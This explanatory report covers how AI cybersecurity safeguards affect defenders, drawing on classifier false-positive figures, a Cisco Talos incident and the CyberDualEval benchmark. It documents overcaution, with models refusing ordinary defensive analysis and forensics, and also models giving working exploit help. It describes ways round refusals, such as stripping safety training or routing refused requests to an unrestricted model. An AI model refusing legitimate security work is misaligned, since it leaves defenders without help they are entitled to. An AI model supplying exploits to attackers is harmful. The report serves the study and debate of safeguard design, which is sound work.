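The classifier that Anthropic added to end the export controls increased false positives in July. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5, a later release, to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, showed a 55% drop in blocked requests, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards no weaker than the old ones.

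If the last two reductions compound, Fable 5.2 blocks about 18% as much as Fable 5 did (0.40 × 0.45). This estimate is rough because one figure measures interventions per session for some users and the other measures blocked requests.

Some of the reduction came from a policy change, since Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let anyone search source code for flaws. Anthropic also seems to have made the classifiers more accurate. It had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Fable 5.1's classifiers also got the maximum score on a separate set of harmful requests, so Anthropic appears to have reduced false positives without letting more plainly harmful requests through. However, a test cannot detect a small decline when the system gets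 the maximum score.

Percentage reductions alone also don't show how much disruption remains. A 60% reduction could leave a security specialist blocked in one session in three or one in thirty, depending on how often they were blocked before.

### When a model refuses during an attack

A wrong block does the most harm when the user is short of time. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, describes a case in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud-hosted model, but the model refused the forensic request. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed their response.

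Cisco Talos calls this kind of friction the "safety penalty" and argues that only defenders face it. Attackers can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one. Few defenders could switch as quickly as Hugging Face, whose business includes hosting such models. Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and to consider a gateway that automatically sends refused requests to a model they control. It also suggests that companies in the same industry could jointly fund an unrestricted model.

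Cisco Talos gives no refusal rate of its own, so its case relies mainly on one incident, in which a model's refusal slowed the investigation but did not prevent it. But a hospital without a second model ready might have had to do the analysis by hand while the intruder was inside its network.

### What CyberDualEval measured

The most detailed measurements come from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026). It tested ten models on 430 examples of vulnerable software from public databases, earlier benchmarks and hacking competitions. For each example, the models had three separate tasks: to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real), and to write an exploit that achieved an attacker's goal, such as stealing private data.

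The researchers treated every analysis task as safe and every exploit task as risky. Proofs of concept vary more in risk, because one may only crash a program while another could become an attack with just a changed command. Three security experts therefore rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how much it would help an attacker. The researchers counted the 157 rated 1 or 2 as safe and the other 273 as risky, for a total of 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

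The ratings were checked by having models write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. Proofs of concept rated 4 raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, while those rated 3 raised them only from 14 to 17 out of 24.

None of the models handled proofs of concept well:

| Model | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused |
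|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (all open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none |

The five strictest models also refused every exploit task, so they gave no harmful help, but they refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. Astra, at the lower end, refused only five analysis tasks. Opus 5.5, at the upper end, must have refused nearly half of the analysis tasks, although these only involved identifying a flaw and explaining it.

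Saebo and colleagues scored each model by adding the share of safe requests it allowed to the share of risky requests it refused, then subtracting 1. A rule that allows all analysis and refuses everything else would score 430/587 + 1 − 1, or 0.733. None of the ten models beat that score, even though the rule doesn't depend on how dangerous a particular proof of concept is. The best model, Astra, scored 0.724.

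The permissive models gave harmful help. On the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check, the open-weight models succeeded 59% to 64% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 22% for Opus 4.8.

Filters run by the provider accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so the results reflect those filters much more than refusal training. Some filters acted late, which wastes a legitimate user's time and money. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal. A late refusal can also fail to stop an attacker. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal.

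The researchers also tried adding an explanation to the request, for example that the user was a student, worked on the software's security team or had a client's permission to test it. This did little to help honest users. On a sample of 50 pieces of software, Opus 5.5 became stricter, allowing 37% to 51% of safe requests with an explanation, down from 53% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more lenient and refused 21% to 51% of risky requests, down from 55%. The other three models tested hardly changed.

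These results overstate how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users in one way, because Saebo and colleagues counted a fallback as a refusal, even though Opus 5 can answer when Opus 5.5's filter fires. They also understate it in another, because the benchmark treats refusing an exploit task as correct, but penetration testers write exploits every day. The results are also uncertain because pairs of experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky only 82% of the time, and each model attempted each task only once.

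### Shaping the answer instead of refusing

A model can also give part of an answer. OpenAI's earlier refusal training taught a model to judge the request and either answer fully or decline. Safe completions, a training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, teaches the model to give the most helpful answer that OpenAI's safety rules allow. A user who asks how to exploit a known flaw might get an explanation of the flaw, the affected versions and the fix, but no working attack code.

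During training, OpenAI scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, and rewards the model with their product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, because its safety score (s) is zero. A bare refusal gets little reward because its helpfulness score (h) is low. The model gets the most reward by giving safe information or suggesting a safe alternative.

OpenAI reported that the method made GPT-5 safer and more helpful than a model trained to refuse, with the largest safety gain on dual-use requests. GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. The method suits the many questions that have a useful general answer and a dangerous detailed one.

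However, the method can help only if the request reaches the model and a partial answer is useful. In cybersecurity, both conditions often fail. In CyberDualEval, almost all of Astra's refusals came from OpenAI's filters, before the model had produced anything. Even without such filters, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced security requests in OpenAI's test. It may have partly helped with some of the rest, but a tester who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable needs the part that the model leaves out.

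### Whether strict safeguards hurt defenders more

Katie Moussouris warned in June that any fix for Amazon's technique would hamper defenders. She argued in July, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that this had happened. The new classifier wrongly flags routine coding and debugging, which she calls the daily work of defence, while attackers could carry on with open-weight and foreign models. She thinks most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, and that other American developers now feel pressure to adopt equally sensitive safeguards.

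She compares the situation to the 1990s, when US export controls on strong encryption led companies to ship browsers with weak ciphers, which made data easier to steal. She wants developers to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and raise computing costs. She argues that the real danger is software flaws, which remain when safeguards stop a model from finding them.

Her argument depends on attackers being able to switch models more easily than defenders. If open-weight models are good enough for attackers, defenders can use them too, and strict safeguards on Fable 5 hinder both sides fairly little. If they aren't, the safeguards are keeping something valuable from attackers.

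Switching models is probably harder for defenders. A company may forbid staff to use Chinese models or lack the hardware to run its own, while a criminal can use whatever works. Even an equal delay could hurt defenders more, because they have to fix every serious flaw and an attacker needs only one. Moussouris is therefore probably right about work that many models can do, such as ordinary debugging. Her argument is weaker for the most difficult exploits, because attackers have fewer substitutes for those.

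The argument for strict safeguards is that they hold defenders back only temporarily, while an attack may do permanent damage. A blocked defender can use another model or work more slowly, but nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's records. Meanwhile, vetted organisations can repair widely used software before attackers get the same skill. Anthropic says that without broad blocks on biology at launch, it would have had to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

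The case for these safeguards is strongest just after a large advance, when few people outside the developer have the new capability and much software is still unpatched. It weakens as open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 catch up, because attackers can use them for more of the work that hosted models block.

Anthropic has loosened its restrictions, which fits the view that legitimate users lose access only temporarily. But it also widens the safety margin for more capable models, as it did for Fable 5.1. If developers do both with each advance, defenders without vetted access will regain the use of older models but always face the tightest restrictions on the newest ones.
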